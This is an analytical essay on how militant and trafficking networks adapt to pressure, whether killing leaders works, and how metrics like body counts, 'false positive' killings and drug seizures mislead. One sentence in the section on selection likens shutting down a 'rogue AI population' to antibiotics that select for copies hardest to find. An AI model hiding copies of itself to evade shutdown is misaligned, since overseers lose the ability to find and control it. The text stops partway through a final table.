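*From Pablo to Osama* (Kenney, 2007) compares Colombian drug smugglers, al-Qaeda and other militant networks, and the agencies that pursue them, drawing partly on interviews with former traffickers. Kenney calls their contest competitive adaptation, because each side keeps changing its methods in response to the other. In his account, a group learns when its members work out what went wrong, change what they do, and turn the change into a routine. Newcomers then pick up the routine without making the mistake themselves.

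Traffickers have some advantages over law enforcement agencies in adapting. A smuggler who loses a load can change the route the same week, whereas an agency may need a new budget, a warrant or another department's agreement before it can respond. The smuggler also risks prison if he fails to adapt. Smugglers can learn police methods from trials, because American prosecutors must show the defence much of their evidence. A defendant's colleagues can then find out which telephone or informant gave him away.

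But agencies learn too, sometimes faster than the groups they pursue. By 1995 Colombian police and the US Drug Enforcement Administration had broken both the Medellín and the Cali cartels, although the drug trade continued. After police infiltrated EncroChat and Sky ECC, two encrypted phone services that criminals favoured, many customers moved to a rival service called ANOM, which the FBI was secretly running. In June 2021 police in more than a dozen countries arrested over 800 people, many of whom had switched phones as a sensible precaution.

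Arrests can also deprive a group of skills. Anyone can read instructions for building a bomb, but making one that works takes practice, and the people who have practised may be in prison. Remaining members have to meet or call each other to pass on what they know, which exposes them to detection. When pressure is only occasional, a group can learn from it and then has time to apply the lesson, as Hamas had between Israeli operations and ransomware crews had after police takedowns.

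### Selection without learning

Suppose a group has 1,000 members, half of them careless and half careful. Each year police catch 40% of the careless members and 10% of the careful ones, and nobody joins. After three years about 108 careless members and 365 careful ones remain. Police caught 25% of the group in the first year, but with the same effort they will catch only about 17% in the fourth. The removal rate, h in the regrowth equation, has fallen even though no member has changed their behaviour.

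Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and attempts to shut down a rogue AI population might similarly select for the copies that are hardest to find. In human groups, recruitment weakens this effect because many recruits are careless. A group that replaces its losses quickly therefore stays easier to catch than one that shrinks to a core of veterans.

Pressure removes the members who are easiest to catch, so those who remain are better at hiding on average, but not necessarily more dangerous. A member who never makes a call, buys a chemical or meets anyone is the hardest to catch, but he is no use to the group. This selection becomes dangerous when the members who hide best are also the most capable of causing harm, for instance when an experienced bomb-maker is also the most disciplined about phones.

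### What happens when a group loses its leader

Researchers have studied decapitation, the targeting of a group's leaders, more closely than most other forms of pressure, but they disagree about whether it works. The political scientist Jenna Jordan compiled 298 incidents in which states did this to militant groups, and reported in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa'ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death* that it is not an effective strategy. Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, found that decapitation makes groups considerably more likely to end. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work*, found that it helps governments fight insurgencies.

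Two studies of American drone strikes in Pakistan seem to conflict. Mir's *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness* credits the campaign with weakening al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. Rigterink's *The Wane of Command* (2020) finds that militants attacked more often after a strike killed their leader. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, by Calderón, Robles and colleagues, finds that removing cartel leaders increased homicides.

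| Study | Cases | Outcome measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 298 incidents of leadership targeting, 1945–2004 | Whether the group collapsed within two years | Groups that kept their leaders | Groups that lost leaders declined less often |
| Price | 207 groups and 204 removals, 1970–2008 | Years until the group's last attack | Groups that had not lost a leader | Groups that lost leaders ended sooner |
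| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns | End of the campaign, government victory, attacks | Attempts that failed | Quicker endings, more victories, fewer attacks |
| Mir | Drone war in Waziristan, 2004–2014 | The groups' ability to operate | Years when US capabilities were weaker | Groups lost capability |
| Rigterink | Drone strikes on leaders in Pakistan | Attacks in the following six months | Strikes that missed the leader | 48–70% more attacks in three of the six months |
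| Calderón and colleagues | Cartel leaders and lieutenants removed in Mexico, 2006–2012 | Homicides | Similar places without a removal | More homicides |

Jordan and Price disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. If a group lost its leader in 1990 and fell apart in 1995, Jordan's two-year test would record a failure and Price's method a success. Price argues that two years is too strict a test because nobody expects a single policy to end a terrorist group so quickly. His own measure dates a group's end to its last attack once two years have passed without another, but its members may since have joined a worse group.

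The effect of losing a leader also depends on a group's age. Price found that groups that lose their leader in their first year are more than eight times as likely to end as groups that don't. The effect halves within about ten years and may disappear after about twenty; al-Qaeda was about 23 years old when bin Laden died. A sample with many old groups will therefore make decapitation look ineffective. Old groups may have learned to cope with losing a leader, but the pattern would appear even without learning, because fragile groups tend to end early.

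A group's structure may also affect whether it survives the loss of its leaders. According to a review from NDU Press (2023), Hamas survived 81 attempts to remove its leaders, which Jordan attributes to its bureaucracy, social services and community support. Jordan doubts that removing leaders has much effect on organisations like Hamas, al-Qaeda or the Islamic State. Price expects leaders to matter most where succession is difficult, and found religious groups especially vulnerable to losing them. According to Fair Observer, religious groups were 80% less likely than nationalist groups to end overall, but almost five times more likely to end after losing a leader.

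Comparing groups whose leaders were hunted with groups whose leaders were not makes decapitation look less effective than it is, because governments put most effort into hunting the leaders of groups they fear, which are often the hardest to destroy. Johnston and Rigterink avoid much of this problem by comparing hits with misses, since whether a leader leaves a house ten minutes before the missile arrives is largely luck. But a near miss may itself frighten a leader into hiding, so this comparison measures only the additional effect of the leader's death, not the effect of being hunted.

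That distinction helps to reconcile the two studies from Pakistan. Mir assessed a whole campaign, and he attributes its results to knowing who is who in the local population and acting quickly on leads. The United States was much better able to do both after 2008. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* he calls it troubling that the strikes worked even though they harmed civilians. Rigterink studied what followed a leader's death in the same campaign. Her evidence suggests that new leaders were weaker and had less control over their men. A group can lose capacity over several years and still carry out more attacks in the months after its leader dies.

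In the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Leadership Targeting and Drones* (2024), Mir said warfare in this domain is likely to be unending and recommended thinking about managing such adversaries. He did not conclude that drones could win the war outright.

Cartels respond differently because the profits survive the boss. Calderón and colleagues describe four ways in which a removal leads to violence, which Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* summarises:

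1. Lieutenants fight over the succession.
2. Rival cartels attack while the group is weak.
3. Low-level members, no longer under control, turn to local crime.
4. The cartel strikes back at the government.

Most of the extra cartel-related killings came in the first six months, but homicides in the general population stayed higher for longer. Beatriz Magaloni, one of the researchers, said drug-related homicides rose by nearly 40% in the affected municipalities, according to East Idaho News' *Mexican Government's War on Drugs Tied to Increase in Homicides*.

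*How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence*, an article on the same Mexican cartels, predicts that removing a leader reduces violence temporarily, but that violence rises again as groups fragment. A research summary by Mexico Violence reports that killing leaders leads to more violence than arresting them, and that beyond a certain point further fragmentation may not increase violence. The studies agree more about the later violence than about the first few months.

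### Rewiring a Dutch cannabis network

The decapitation studies mostly treat a group as a single unit that survives or dies. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot examined a group's internal structure in a 2014 simulation, which Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarises. They used Dutch police intelligence and arrest records from 2008 to 2012 to reconstruct a regional criminal network, then selected the people involved in growing cannabis and identified their roles. Coordinators and the owners of "growshops", which sell growing equipment, connected the chain. Specialists, such as people who could tamper with a building's electricity supply, were scarce.

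The simulation removed members in five ways. Two targeted people in influential positions, two targeted people with valuable skills or roles, and one removed people at random. After each removal, the network formed new links to replace the lost ones. Depending on which of three rules applied, a new link could go to anyone, to someone socially close, or to someone who already had many contacts.

None of the five strategies disrupted the network, and in some cases it became more efficient, meaning that fewer steps separated its members. For example, an arrest could have this effect on five people who work in a chain, A–B–C–D–E, where each deals only with his neighbours. If we score each pair as 1 divided by the number of steps between them, the average score is 0.64. If police arrest C, a middleman the group did not need, and B starts dealing directly with D, the chain becomes A–B–D–E and the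 average rises to 0.72.

The same repair also exposes the group. In the chain of five, an arrested member knows on average 40% of the others. In the chain of four he knows 50%, so an arrest, informant or tapped phone reveals more. Although their simulated police made the drug trade work better in the short term, Duijn and colleagues recommended acting early, before a network is well organised, and continuing for years, because each repair exposes more of the network.

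Other simulations give more favourable results for the police. Bright and colleagues (2017), in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations*, compared five strategies with random arrests and found that removing brokers, who connect otherwise separate people, broke up networks in the fewest steps. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on an online drug market with 7,295 users. Removing key members worked only on a large scale. With fewer resources, police deterred more trade by removing many marginal users or by flooding the market with false signals.

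In practice, police can rarely choose targets so precisely. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) examined Brazilian raids on a dark-web forum where users shared child abuse material. Breaking up the network's core would have meant targeting about 60% of it, and the actual arrests did about as much damage to the network as random arrests would have. Data on covert networks, including police files, are also often incomplete, inaccurate and unreliable (Lambiotte, 2025), and simulations built on them have the same flaws.

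### Security against efficiency

Members of a secret group need contact with one another to get anything done, but every contact can expose them. In a simple model of this trade-off between security and efficiency, each member adds one unit to what a cell can do and a 5% chance of giving the whole cell away. A cell of n members then has an expected output of n × 0.95ⁿ, which peaks at about 7.2 units with 19 or 20 members. If pressure doubles the risk to 10% per member, the best size falls to 9 or 10. The smaller cell has about the same chance of escaping detection, a little over a third, but its expected output is only about 3.5 units.

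Something similar happened in a real drug network. *Come at the king, you best not miss* (Berlusconi, 2021) studied Operation Cicala, a two-year Italian investigation of a group that brought cocaine and hashish from Spain to Italy. In June 2009, because two police forces had failed to coordinate, one of them arrested the group's best-connected member, whose transport company carried the drugs. The other force kept listening to the rest of the group for another year, so there are records from before and after the arrest.

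| | Before the arrest | First period after | Second period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in days | 217 | 197 | 197 |
| People observed | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Average contacts per person | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Drug consignments | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The traffickers made fewer calls, senior members stepped back from daily work, and messages went through intermediaries. The group lost its trucks and some suppliers and turned to moving drugs by car. It was recovering when police arrested most of its members in July 2010.

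Berlusconi points out that this contradicts the prediction of Duijn and colleagues that a disrupted network becomes more efficient. She suspects that simulations underestimate how hard it is to find a replacement whom criminals can trust. In the example of the chain, B and D may not know each other, or may each suspect that the other talked. Her evidence comes from a single network, which drug seizures were also hurting at the time, and the police may have missed new members who used phones they weren't tapping. But it records what traffickers actually did, so I would give it more weight than the simulation as evidence of what happens in the first months after an arrest.

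The IRA accepted a similar loss. In the late 1970s, after informers and interrogations had damaged it badly, it moved much of its fighting force into small cells whose members knew few others. It had killed more than 200 people in 1972 but killed fewer than 100 in every year of the 1980s, although British security measures and political changes also contributed to the fall. The smaller organisation could still mount a very serious attack. In 1984 its bomb at a Brighton hotel killed five people and nearly killed the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher.

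A newer Dutch simulation allows for a worse result, in which a group hides better and also does more. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) uses police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 to simulate people who decide whether to commit crimes and whom to work with, weighing the gains against the risks. The simulated interventions arrested some people, turned others into informants and drew others back into lawful life. Arresting the people who linked others together reduced crime at first, but the effect faded. In some runs crime rose while the number of visible links between criminals fell, which the paper calls "criminal opacity amplification".

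The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes the result of crackdowns as smaller, more specialised groups, and recommends continuing, adaptive pressure over single large operations. Its real-world example is Operation Venetic, which used EncroChat messages and led to more than 800 arrests. Within months, Dutch authorities were reporting massive drug seizures in Rotterdam, and British drug markets had rebounded. However, other traffickers could have caused this recovery without any of the damaged groups adapting, and the seizures may also reflect better police work.

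### Telling a weaker group from a better-hidden one

Pressure is most likely to leave a group weaker when the group is young, when its leaders or specialists are hard to replace, and when the next blow lands before it has recovered from the last. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of Brazilian police intelligence, expresses the last condition as a recovery time, within which repeated police strikes would stop the network from rewiring between blows. The Cicala traffickers took about nine months after the arrest to resume consignments with any regularity, so a second arrest that autumn would probably have done more damage than one the following summer.

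Pressure is more likely to backfire when a large income outlasts the leader, when the leader had been restraining his followers, or when the pressure stops after removing the weaker members. In the spring of 2010 American and Iraqi forces killed the two top leaders of the Islamic State's predecessor in Iraq, and the American commander said they had killed or captured 34 of its 42 senior figures. The remaining members were few but experienced. American troops left at the end of 2011, Syria's civil war gave the group a refuge, and within three years it held Mosul under the man who had taken over in 2010. The pressure worked while it lasted but did not prevent a capable successor from emerging.

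Arrests can fall because a group has weakened or because it has become better at hiding, so a defender needs evidence that does not depend on his own success in finding people. One source is a list he did not compile, such as the names a defector gives. Suppose police have identified 300 members, and a defector names 40 people, 30 of whom police already knew. Police then know about 75% of the group, which puts its size at roughly 400. Two years later they can identify only 150 members, and they already knew 15 of the 40 people a new defector names. They now know about 37.5% of the group, so its size is still roughly 400. If they had known 30 of the second 40, the group would have halved to about 200.

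The time a group takes to recover also helps show whether it is adapting. If it takes three months to replace a bomb-maker or reopen a smuggling route after one raid, and six months after the next, it is adapting too slowly to keep up with the pressure. If the interval shortens, its members are probably learning. A group may also be improving while its numbers fall if it attacks less often but a smaller share of its attacks fail, or if it needs fewer people for each attack.

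Neither check is easy. Defectors know their own part of an organisation best, and if police were already watching that part, the group will look smaller than it is. Several lists of members from unconnected sources would reduce the error, but few people in a group that has reorganised into separate cells can name 40 others.

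## Measures of success that mislead

The fifth premise of the managed-threat argument is that the defender can see the adversary's true state. Defectors' lists and recovery times give some idea of it, but governments mostly judge by numbers that their own forces produce. Measures of activity count what the defender does, such as raids, arrests and drug seizures. Measures of attrition count the adversary's losses, mainly people killed and captured. Measures of outcome count the harm that remains, such as attacks and deaths, or track the price and purity of drugs to show how well the market is supplied.

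Counts of raids, kills and attacks can all improve while the threat grows. A government that doubles its special forces can double its raids, even if the extra raids hit empty houses. Kills may rise because a group has grown and soldiers meet its fighters more often. Attacks may fall because a group is training for a larger one, or because it already controls a district and has nobody left there to fight.

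### Body counts in Vietnam

General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, wanted to reach a "crossover point" at which the communists lost men faster than they could replace them. The war had no front line to track, so his staff relied on the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported.

US commanders in Vietnam competed over enemy body counts, and soldiers could report almost any dead Vietnamese as an enemy. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta but recovered fewer than 750 weapons. An Army inspector general estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 civilians had died. Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, later surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61% of those who replied said the counts were often inflated.

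Even an accurate count of enemy dead would have misled. Pentagon analysts found in 1967 that the communists started most of the fighting, so they could limit their losses by avoiding battle. Westmoreland's command also left part-time militia out of its estimate of enemy strength, over the objections of CIA analysts. If a command counts dead militiamen as losses but leaves living ones out of the total, its figures overstate how fast the enemy is shrinking. In November 1967 Westmoreland said that the end was coming into view. Ten weeks later the communists attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

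An article for History News Network says there were so many statistics on the Vietnam War that any commentator could find some to support his forecast. *Goodhart's Law* (2022), from the US military research organisation CNA, cites the war's body counts as an example of the rule named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Colombia's "false positives"

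Colombia's army rewarded kills in its war with the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla movement. Soldiers murdered civilians and dressed them as guerrillas killed in combat, a practice Colombians call "false positives" (The Rio Times, *Colombia Peace Court Sentences 5 Ex-Soldiers*, 2026). Most victims were poor young people, and soldiers lured some with false job offers.

The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created by the 2016 peace agreement, has documented 7,961 victims between 1990 and 2016, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos*. Its 2021 figure of 6,402 covered only 2002 to 2008. Blu Radio's *Son 7.837 casos* reports that an earlier increase, in April 2026, came from the longer period and from new sources, including nearly 1,000 reports from victims. Proof in court takes longer, and rulings had established the circumstances of 2,374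 killings by 2025, according to Infobae's *JEP ha identificado plenamente a 1.956 víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026).

Álvaro Uribe, president from 2002 to 2010, objects that the larger total blames him for 18 years in which he did not govern (Infobae's *Álvaro Uribe Vélez acusó a Gustavo Petro y a Iván Cepeda*, 2026). His complaint about how people use the total is fair, but the killings peaked while he was in office. Noticias Caracol's *Aumenta el número de víctimas de falsos positivos en Colombia* reports that the court's national investigation counted 2,702 civilians killed between 2002 and 2008, 2,077 of them from 2005 onwards.

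JEP (2025), by the Colombian court of that name, gives the clearest account of the incentives. The court examined 796 combat kills reported by 19 units on the Caribbean coast and found that 604 of them, or 76%, were illegal. The number of victims of those units rose from 24 in 2004 to 257 in 2007. One brigade's commanders had to promise a minimum number of kills, and later an increase of 20%, then 10%, on the previous year. These targets took no account of a unit's size or mission, so squads set up to fight kidnapping had to meet them too. Commanders ranked units by kills and rewarded soldiers with leave, special lunches, bicycles and household appliances.

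A quota like this gets harder to meet as a unit succeeds. Suppose a unit must report 10% more kills each year while the number of guerrillas in its area falls by 10% a year. After five years the quota is 61% higher and there are 41% fewer guerrillas, so the unit must kill 2.7 times as large a share of them. The easiest way to meet the target is to kill people who are not guerrillas. The court's president, Danilo Rojas Betancourth, said that the number of victims rose as guerrilla and paramilitary activity fell. In 2007, soldiers murdered more than eight people in this way for every victim of the FARC's military actions.

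Colombia's Ministry of Defence tracked combat kills as a sign that it was defeating the enemy. Better information was available from early 2006, as the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and Colombia's ombudsman passed on complaints about the killings, but commanders dismissed these as "legal warfare". In November 2026 the court named ten retired generals as among those most responsible.

### What a drug seizure measures

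The quantity of drugs that police seize equals the quantity shipped multiplied by the share they intercept, so a record haul can mean better policing or more drugs being shipped.

| Situation | Shipped (tonnes) | Share intercepted | Seized (tonnes) | Delivered (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| Better policing | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 700 |
| Larger supply | 1,500 | 20% | 300 | 1,200 |

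In both of the lower rows, a police chief could announce that seizures had risen by half.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that world cocaine seizures rose by 68% between 2019 and 2023, to a record 2,275 tonnes, while production roughly doubled to about 3,700 tonnes. The rise in seizures is therefore not evidence that less cocaine reached users. Subtracting seizures from production would give a falsely precise estimate of how much did, because seized cocaine is often diluted and the production figures refer to pure cocaine.

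Price and purity together are a better guide to supply than either alone. If a gram costs $100 and is 50% pure, a user pays $200 for each pure gram. If purity then rises to 80%, a pure gram costs $125, so the drug has become cheaper even though its street price is the same. A 2013 study led by the epidemiologist Dan Werb found that US cannabis seizures rose by 465% between 1990 and 2010, while the price of cannabis, adjusted for potency, fell by 86% between 1990 and 2007.

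A drug's price can also mislead, because it falls when people give up the drug as well as when supply grows. Overdose deaths depend on how poisonous the supply is and whether users can get naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Analysts need several of these measures, since each has a different weakness.

### The strikes on alleged drug boats

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that the strike of 30 November 2026 was the 73rd to be disclosed. It cites an Associated Press count of at least 246 dead and a UPI count of at least 249.

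President Trump has said that each boat destroyed saves 25,000 American lives. At that rate, 73 strikes would have saved more than 1.8 million people, about 23 times the number of Americans who died of overdoses in 2024. NPR's *Trump's counterterrorism strategy makes targeting drug cartels the top priority* reports a more careful claim by Sebastian Gorka, the White House counterterrorism chief, that drugs from the cartels had killed far more Americans than all the country's wars since the Second World War. His claim is an argument for treating drugs as a serious problem, but it doesn't show whether sinking boats reduces the supply.

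Official estimates of overdose deaths were already falling sharply before the first strike, from about 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024. Fentanyl, the drug behind most of these deaths, comes mainly from Mexico by land, while the boats on these routes mostly carry cocaine. Cocaine was involved in about 22,000 deaths in 2024, many of which also involved fentanyl. A further fall after September 2025 therefore can't by itself show that the strikes worked.

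The quantities are small too. If every strike sank two tonnes of cocaine, the 73 strikes would have removed 146 tonnes in 15 months, about 3% of world production over that time at the 2023 rate. The US Coast Guard reported seizing about 230 tonnes in the year to September 2025, and it has kept stopping boats without killing their crews (Bertrand, 2026, *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes*).

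Sinking drug cargoes would not raise the street price much. Suppose a kilogram costs a trafficker $5,000 to buy and ship, and brings in $100,000 when sold by the gram in an American city. If the navy sinks one load in ten, he must send 1.11 kilograms for each one that arrives, which adds about $555, or roughly half a per cent of the retail price. Supporters of the strikes could reply that crews will demand far more money to risk death than to risk prison. If so, a lasting rise in the price of a pure gram would be much stronger evidence for the policy than the number of boats sunk.

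The strikes had killed at least 115 people by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *8 killed in US attack on alleged drug boats in eastern Pacific*, or about 29 a month. Over the next 11 months they killed about 12 a month. The count alone doesn't show why the rate fell. Smugglers may have been frightened off or moved their cocaine into shipping containers, or the military may have attacked less often.

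In both the Colombian and US cases, the organisation doing the killing also decides how to classify the dead, though nobody has shown that US forces kill to meet a quota, as Colombian soldiers did. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports that Southern Command, which runs the US campaign, did not identify the six people it killed on 30 November and released no evidence except a video. It also describes a lawsuit by Ecuadorian fishermen who say US drones hit their boat in March, hours after Ecuador's navy had inspected it and found no contraband. After a Coast Guard seizure, the cargo can be tested and a court can acquit the crew, but a missile destroys most of the evidence that could reveal a mistake.

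The administration calls the strikes lawful self-defence in an armed conflict with cartels. The UN special rapporteur Ben Saul has called them unlawful and said they plausibly amount to crimes against humanity.

### Afghanistan and the Islamic State

In Afghanistan, measures of military activity rose while measures of security worsened. American aircraft released more than 7,400 bombs and missiles there in 2019, the most in at least a decade. In the last three months of that year, the Taliban and other insurgents carried out more attacks than in any fourth quarter since records began in 2010.

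The coalition also struggled to measure outcomes. It reported a 7% fall in enemy attacks for 2012, admitted in early 2013 that there had been no fall, and then stopped publishing the figures. In 2018 the US military stopped assessing which side controlled each district, saying the results were of little use to commanders. By then the Afghan government controlled or influenced only a little over half of the districts. Less than three years later the Taliban took Kabul. *Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan* (White, 2017) traces part of the problem to assessment methods designed for conventional wars, which end when one side's army loses.

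Attrition figures for the Islamic State were hard to interpret. In September 2014 the CIA estimated that the group had between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters. The coalition said it had killed about 20,000 over roughly the following year, yet in early 2016 the official estimate was still 19,000 to 25,000. If all these figures were right, the group had replaced most of its losses, partly with foreign volunteers. But the CIA's first estimate may have been too low, or the coalition may have counted civilians and coerced locals as fighters. Territory was a better measure in those years because outsiders could check who held a city such as Ramadi. Territory stopped being a useful measure after the group lost its last village in 2019 and went underground.

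### Why campaigns without an end are more exposed

A conventional war eventually tests reports of success, because an army that claims to have destroyed the enemy must still march into the enemy's capital. A campaign to manage a threat has no such test, so officers can be wrong for years without finding out. They still have to justify next year's budget, and whatever they measure easily becomes the goal. Small Wars Journal describes growing pressure on US commanders to demonstrate progress, and criticises Army doctrine for giving them a process for assessing campaigns but no method for measuring effects. The easiest numbers to collect are often those listed in War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?*, such as munitions used, body counts and money spent.

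Because arrests also fall when suppression works, an agency that reports the fall honestly may lose staff to one with busier statistics.

Quiet is an even worse measure of success when the defender only wants calm, because the adversary can stay quiet while it prepares an attack, as Hamas did before October 2023.

### Better evidence

Ben Connable of RAND is the best-known critic of these methods in counterinsurgency. His 2012 monograph examined American assessment practice through early 2011, including case studies of Vietnam and Afghanistan, and found that it relied too heavily on centrally aggregated numbers that were "often inaccurate and misleading", according to Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012).

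Totals can hide important local changes. If attacks fall from 100 to 40 a month in a remote valley but rise from 20 to 60 along the road that supplies the capital, the national total falls by 17%, even though the insurgents may be about to cut off the government. Connable proposed "contextual assessment", in which people who know each area explain its figures and headquarters keeps those explanations alongside the totals.

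Commanders can write misleading explanations as easily as they can inflate counts, so Connable's method still needs outside checks. According to a review of *Embracing the Fog of War* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, assessment has to inform taxpayers about a war as well as guide strategists. Officials who must reassure the public have a reason to choose flattering figures, so someone outside their chain of command should be able to inspect the records. Colombia had such outsiders in the Red Cross and the ombudsman, but commanders were free to ignore them.

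Some indicators are hard for an adversary to fake. David Kilcullen, an Australian adviser to American commanders, suggested in 2009 watching the price of vegetables brought into an Afghan district from elsewhere. Traders charge more when roads are dangerous or gunmen demand payment at checkpoints. To lower the price, insurgents would have to stop robbing traders, which would be a real improvement. For drugs, laboratories can test samples bought undercover, and many European cities measure cocaine residues in sewage, which cartels cannot easily alter.

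Planners can also commit to a measure of success before the results arrive. Small Wars Journal recommends writing down a theory of change, meaning the steps by which an operation should produce its result, so that each assumption can be tested. For the boat strikes, the steps might be that crews refuse to sail, traffickers pay them more, and the price per pure gram rises by a stated amount within a year. If the price did not rise, officials could not cite the number of boats struck as success instead.

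Such indicators work best for harms that occur often, like extortion or drug sales. They are much less useful for detecting a rare attack that a small team is preparing in secret. Vegetable prices in Gaza, for example, would not have revealed the plan to storm the border.

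## Accepting that some attacks will succeed

No indicator reveals every plot, so a government that manages a threat must expect some attacks to succeed. The argument for managing threats holds only if the worst of those attacks are tolerable and the public is willing to bear the harm year after year. Politicians rarely say this publicly, and the reaction to two who did helps explain why.

### An "acceptable level" and a "nuisance"

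In October 1971 Reginald Maudling, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, told Parliament that government policy was "to defeat terrorism", according to Hansard (1971), the official record. Seven weeks later he told reporters in Northern Ireland that he didn't think one could speak of defeating the IRA, and that the security forces aimed to reduce its violence to "something like an acceptable level".

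Simon Winchester of the Guardian discussed the remark on BBC radio that day, in a broadcast transcribed in PRONI's *William Hardcastle, World at One* (1971). He said that some officers had been saying the same thing the week before, and that Maudling would not say what the level was. He expected the admission to depress hard-line Loyalists, who thought a disbanded police reserve could have fought the IRA better than the army. The unionist politician Ian Paisley replied that no level of violence was acceptable. Nearly 500 people died in the conflict the following year, about one for every 3,000 residents.

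The phrase was still controversial in 2010, when Hugh Orde, who had recently stepped down as Northern Ireland's police chief, suggested that attacks by dissident republicans might be at an "acceptable level", far below the level of 1971. A unionist member of the regional assembly called the comment outrageous.

In October 2004 John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for US president, told the New York Times Magazine that Americans had to get back to a time when "terrorists are not the focus of our lives, but they're a nuisance". As a former prosecutor, he knew that the state would never end illegal gambling or prostitution, but it could stop organised crime from threatening people's lives every day. A Republican advertisement put the words "Terrorists are a nuisance" beside his picture. FactCheck.org pointed out in *An Avalanche of Misinformation* (2004) that Kerry had described a goal, not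 the present threat.

President George W. Bush told a rally that his goal was "not to reduce terror to some acceptable level of nuisance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Attack Ad Is Questioned* (2004). Yet six weeks earlier he had said of the war on terror, "I don't think you can win it", and opponents attacked him for it. Both presidential candidates then hardened their language. Bush promised to win, and John Kerry promised to kill the terrorists.

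Rudolph Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, asked how anyone could explain an acceptable level of terrorism to its victims. His question confuses expecting an attack with approving of it. A fire service expects some people to die in house fires every year, and still sends an engine to every fire. But his objection still has some force, because a government that limits its spending has decided not to prevent some deaths that it could have prevented, and after an attack those victims can be identified.

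### What governments promise now

In September 2014 President Obama promised to "degrade and ultimately destroy" the Islamic State. "Degrade" described the planned American air strikes, but he set no date for destroying the group. Britain's stated aim has been more modest since it first published its counterterrorism strategy in 2006. It seeks to reduce the risk from terrorism so that people can go about their lives freely and with confidence, which is close to Maudling's aim but avoids the word "acceptable".

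The US counterterrorism strategy released on 6 May 2026 promises much more. It ranks cartels and gangs first, jihadist groups second and violent left-wing extremists third (Jacobson, *A Counterterrorism Strategy Disconnected from the Terrorist Landscape*, 2026). Trump's first-term strategy called radical Islamist terrorists the main transnational threat. Sebastian Gorka, the White House counterterrorism chief, said the new strategy's first priority was the "neutralization of hemispheric terror threats" (Small Wars Journal, *2026 Counterterrorism Strategy*, 2026). The government would incapacitate cartels until they could no longer bring drugs, members or trafficking victims into the country.

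In CBS News' *U.S. to press allies to bolster counterterrorism efforts under new strategy* (2026), Gorka says pressure on the main jihadist groups will last until they can no longer recruit. He says neutralising a threat can mean arresting people, killing them or cutting off their money. An official could therefore claim to have neutralised a group that later recovers.

The strategy promises to end threats but relies on methods that suppress them. In *The future of US counterterrorism* (Bogan, Plitsas and colleagues, 2026), Danielle Cosgrove writes that disruption can suppress networks but rarely removes the conditions that let them regenerate. Edward Bogan, a retired CIA officer, notes that the strategy cites the victims of drugs without seriously addressing American demand for drugs. The funding also falls short of the strategy's ambition. Jacobson reports that the State Department requested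 $240 million in counterterrorism assistance for 2027, 27% less than the $330 million in the Biden administration's last request.

### How much terrorism is tolerable

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argue that Western countries outside war zones already face a tolerable level of terrorism. They start by comparing it with other causes of death. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) cites a review of 132 US regulatory decisions on cancer-causing substances in the environment. Regulators never acted when a person's annual chance of death was below 1 in 700,000. Regulators in several rich countries generally treat risks above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000, as unacceptable.

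The figures below come from Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, a 2018 article.

| Hazard | Period | Annual chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents, United States | 2014 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Terrorism, Northern Ireland | 1970–2015 | 1 in 52,000 |
| Terrorism, United States | 2001 only | 1 in 101,000 |
| Drowning in a bathtub, United States | 2011 | 1 in 725,000 |
| Terrorism, United States | 1970–2016 | 1 in 4,000,000 |
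| Lightning, United States | 2006–2015 | 1 in 9,800,000 |
| Terrorism, United States | 2002–2016 | 1 in 39,000,000 |

By these standards Americans face an acceptable risk from terrorism, whereas people in Northern Ireland faced an unacceptable one averaged over 45 years.

Mueller and Stewart then ask whether the spending is worth it. A security measure pays for itself if

p × L × r ≥ C

where p is the number of attacks a year that would succeed without it, L is the loss from each attack, r is the share of that loss the measure prevents, and C is its annual cost. In Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, they apply this to the $75 billion a year that the United States added to domestic counterterrorism after 2001. They assume that the extra money prevented half of all losses. For attacks like the London bombings of 2005, which they value at $5 billion, p would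 have to be at least 75 ÷ (5 × 0.5), or 30 a year. The money would have to stop 15 of them.

| Type of attack | Estimated loss | Attacks the extra $75 billion would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
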